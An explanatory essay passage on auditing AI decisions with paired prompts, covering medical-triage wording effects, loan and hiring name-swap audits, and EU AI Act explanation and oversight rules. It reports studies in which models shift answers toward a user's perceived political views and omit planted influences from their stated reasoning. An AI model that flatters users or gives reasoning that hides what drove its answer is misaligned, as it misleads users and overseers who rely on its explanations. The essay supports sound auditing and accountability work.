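In medicine, an audit also has to establish which changes should leave the advice the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 6,232 case descriptions. Some changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the patient sound anxious and uncertain or more emotional and colloquial. Five models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. The researchers counted as correct the majority view of three physicians who read the original wording.

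GPT-4o gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time on the original wording, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5%). Emotional, colloquial language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Changing gender had less effect on both models.

Some of these changes might be sensible, because an emotional description can suggest a more serious illness. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the edit. Across the four kinds of edit, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still lost about 3.5 points on average, Qwen lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but the comparison favors them because the researchers selected cases on which physicians were stable. The models' losses are stronger evidence, although all five models are now old.

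Personal information in a prompt can also change the answer. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), all 13 models shifted their answers toward the views they associated with the user's political identity, even if the user expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward a stated opinion when the prompt gave no identity, but Kimi K2.5 shifted away from it. The model most affected by identity was not the one most affected by opinion, so auditing for one effect does not cover the other.

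Developers run related tests themselves. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five political slants, and Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026).

### What models leave out of their reasons

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can omit such influences from their stated reasons. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they planted cues in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their step-by-step reasoning.

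Newer models, which developers train to reason at length, do this less consistently. Young gave 12 of them 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. These rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

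A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. People who see only the final answer are therefore much less likely to learn what influenced it.

The problem also occurs without planted hints, though they may exaggerate it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 leading models pairs of questions with opposite answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that comparing places on different continents made no sense. Such contradictions affected between 0.04% and 13% of the 4,834 pairs, depending on the model. In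 their automated investigations, Karvonen and colleagues also found everyday cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision.

When a model's reasoning mentions an attribute, that is a useful lead, but the absence of a mention is weak evidence that the attribute had no effect. Auditors still have to change the attribute in the prompt and compare the decisions.

### An average effect and one person's case

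Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 loan applications twice, once with name A and once with name B. The system approves 500 with name A and 550 with name B, so the average effect is 5 points. Several patterns could produce this result, including these two:

| Pattern | Approved only with A | Approved only with B | Same decision with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name only ever helps B | 0 | 50 | 950 |
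| The name matters in both directions | 70 | 120 | 810 |

In both patterns, most decisions stay the same when the name changes. Of the 500 applications refused with name A, 50 would have succeeded with name B in the first pattern and 120 in the second. A refused applicant who knows only the 5-point effect cannot tell whether name B would have changed their own result.

If the model's decisions are random, there may be no such group. Suppose that every application has a 50% chance of approval with name A and a 55% chance with name B. The two decisions would differ in about half of the pairs, but so would two decisions on the same application with name A. Name A would slightly reduce every applicant's chances without clearly deciding anyone's case.

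In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 made the same decision in 94.2% of pairs, and nearly a third of the remaining pairs favored the Black applicant. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average effect in favor of Black names, at 3.01 points. Its decisions differed in 3,643 pairs, and these two figures imply that about 1,460 of those pairs favored the White applicant. Some of these differences may have had nothing to do with race, because any change of name might have caused them. Comparing pairs of White names would show how many differences occur without a change of race.

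An average effect can still support oversight because the people responsible for a system make decisions about the whole system. If 100,000 people apply under names like A, a 5-percentage-point effect means about 5,000 fewer approvals than the same applications would receive under names like B. A bank can replace the model or remove names from the prompt without knowing who those 5,000 people are. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

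An average effect of zero can conceal changes in individual decisions, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Auditors should therefore also report how many decisions changed in each direction, and how many changed when they repeated the same prompt.

Explaining why one person was refused requires repeated tests of that person's own application. Even then, if changing the name raises the approval rate from 50% to 55%, the accurate explanation is that the name slightly lowered the applicant's chances, not that it caused the refusal.

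### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for recruitment and credit checks. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

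The organization using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice does not have this right, because no organization has made a decision about them.

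The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

A paired-prompt audit could help meet the first of these requirements by showing supervisors which irrelevant details change the output. Written reasons for each recommendation may make the last requirement harder to meet, as GPT-4's reasons seem to have done in the global health competition.

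Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under *Article 113 entry into force and application*, most high-risk rules, including Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

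It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. But the right exists only if a system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also points to the later date. If a high-risk system was in use before the high-risk rules took effect, the Act generally covers its operators only if its design changes significantly afterward. This exception would cover every system in use today, and some might remain outside Article 86 even after 2027, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. People who want an explanation now would be unwise to rely on Article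 86 alone. They may have a similar right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to an AlgoSoc commentary, Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it overlaps with that right and covers only high-risk systems.

The amendment also makes audits easier. The Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organizations using those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The permission applies now and covers only processing that is strictly necessary. An audit with invented applicants may not need it, but an audit of a system's decisions about real people often will.

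### Could a counterfactual explanation satisfy Article 86?

An employer might reject an applicant after a language model recommends doing so, then explain that the model would have recommended an interview if the applicant had had five years of experience instead of three. Article 86 does not prescribe a method of explanation, so its text does not rule this one out.

Goethals and colleagues presume that explaining the AI system's role includes explaining why it produced its output for the person affected. A counterfactual explanation does this for the person's case, in a sentence they can understand. It also fits the view of Wachter and colleagues that people can understand and contest a decision without an account of the system's internal logic.

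*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, says that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, on the website of Austria's Sozialministerium, similarly says that an explanation is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. For example, if a counterfactual shows a job applicant that more experience would have changed the decision, the applicant can point out that the employer overlooked an earlier job.

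A paired-prompt audit explains only the model's recommendation, while Article 86 of the EU AI Act also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure. The applicant needs to know whether a recruiter read the application, whether the recruiter could disagree with the recommendation, and what else counted. If the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, a different recommendation would not have changed the decision.

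The applicant also cannot check the explanation, because they have no access to the system and cannot see the instructions that surrounded their application. Those instructions may matter more than anything the applicant wrote. If the employer told the model to reject anyone with less than five years of experience, the counterfactual about experience is true, but it leaves out that the employer set the rule. The employer may not see every instruction either, because the company that supplied the software may have added its own. Several counterfactuals can also be true at once, so the employer can choose the least embarrassing one.

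A counterfactual explanation therefore seems able to meet only part of the duty. A better explanation would add the relevant instructions, the recruiter's role and the results of tests the applicant asks for. For example, the employer could report that the model recommended rejection in 27 of 30 runs on the unchanged application, in 6 of 30 with two more years of experience, and in 26 of 30 with the applicant's gender changed. It could also report that its instructions asked for five years of experience, and that a recruiter read the application and agreed with the recommendation.

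The applicant would still have to trust the employer's figures unless a regulator or independent auditor could repeat the runs. They could do so only if the employer keeps the complete prompt, the settings and a record of the exact model version, and if that version is still available when the applicant complains.
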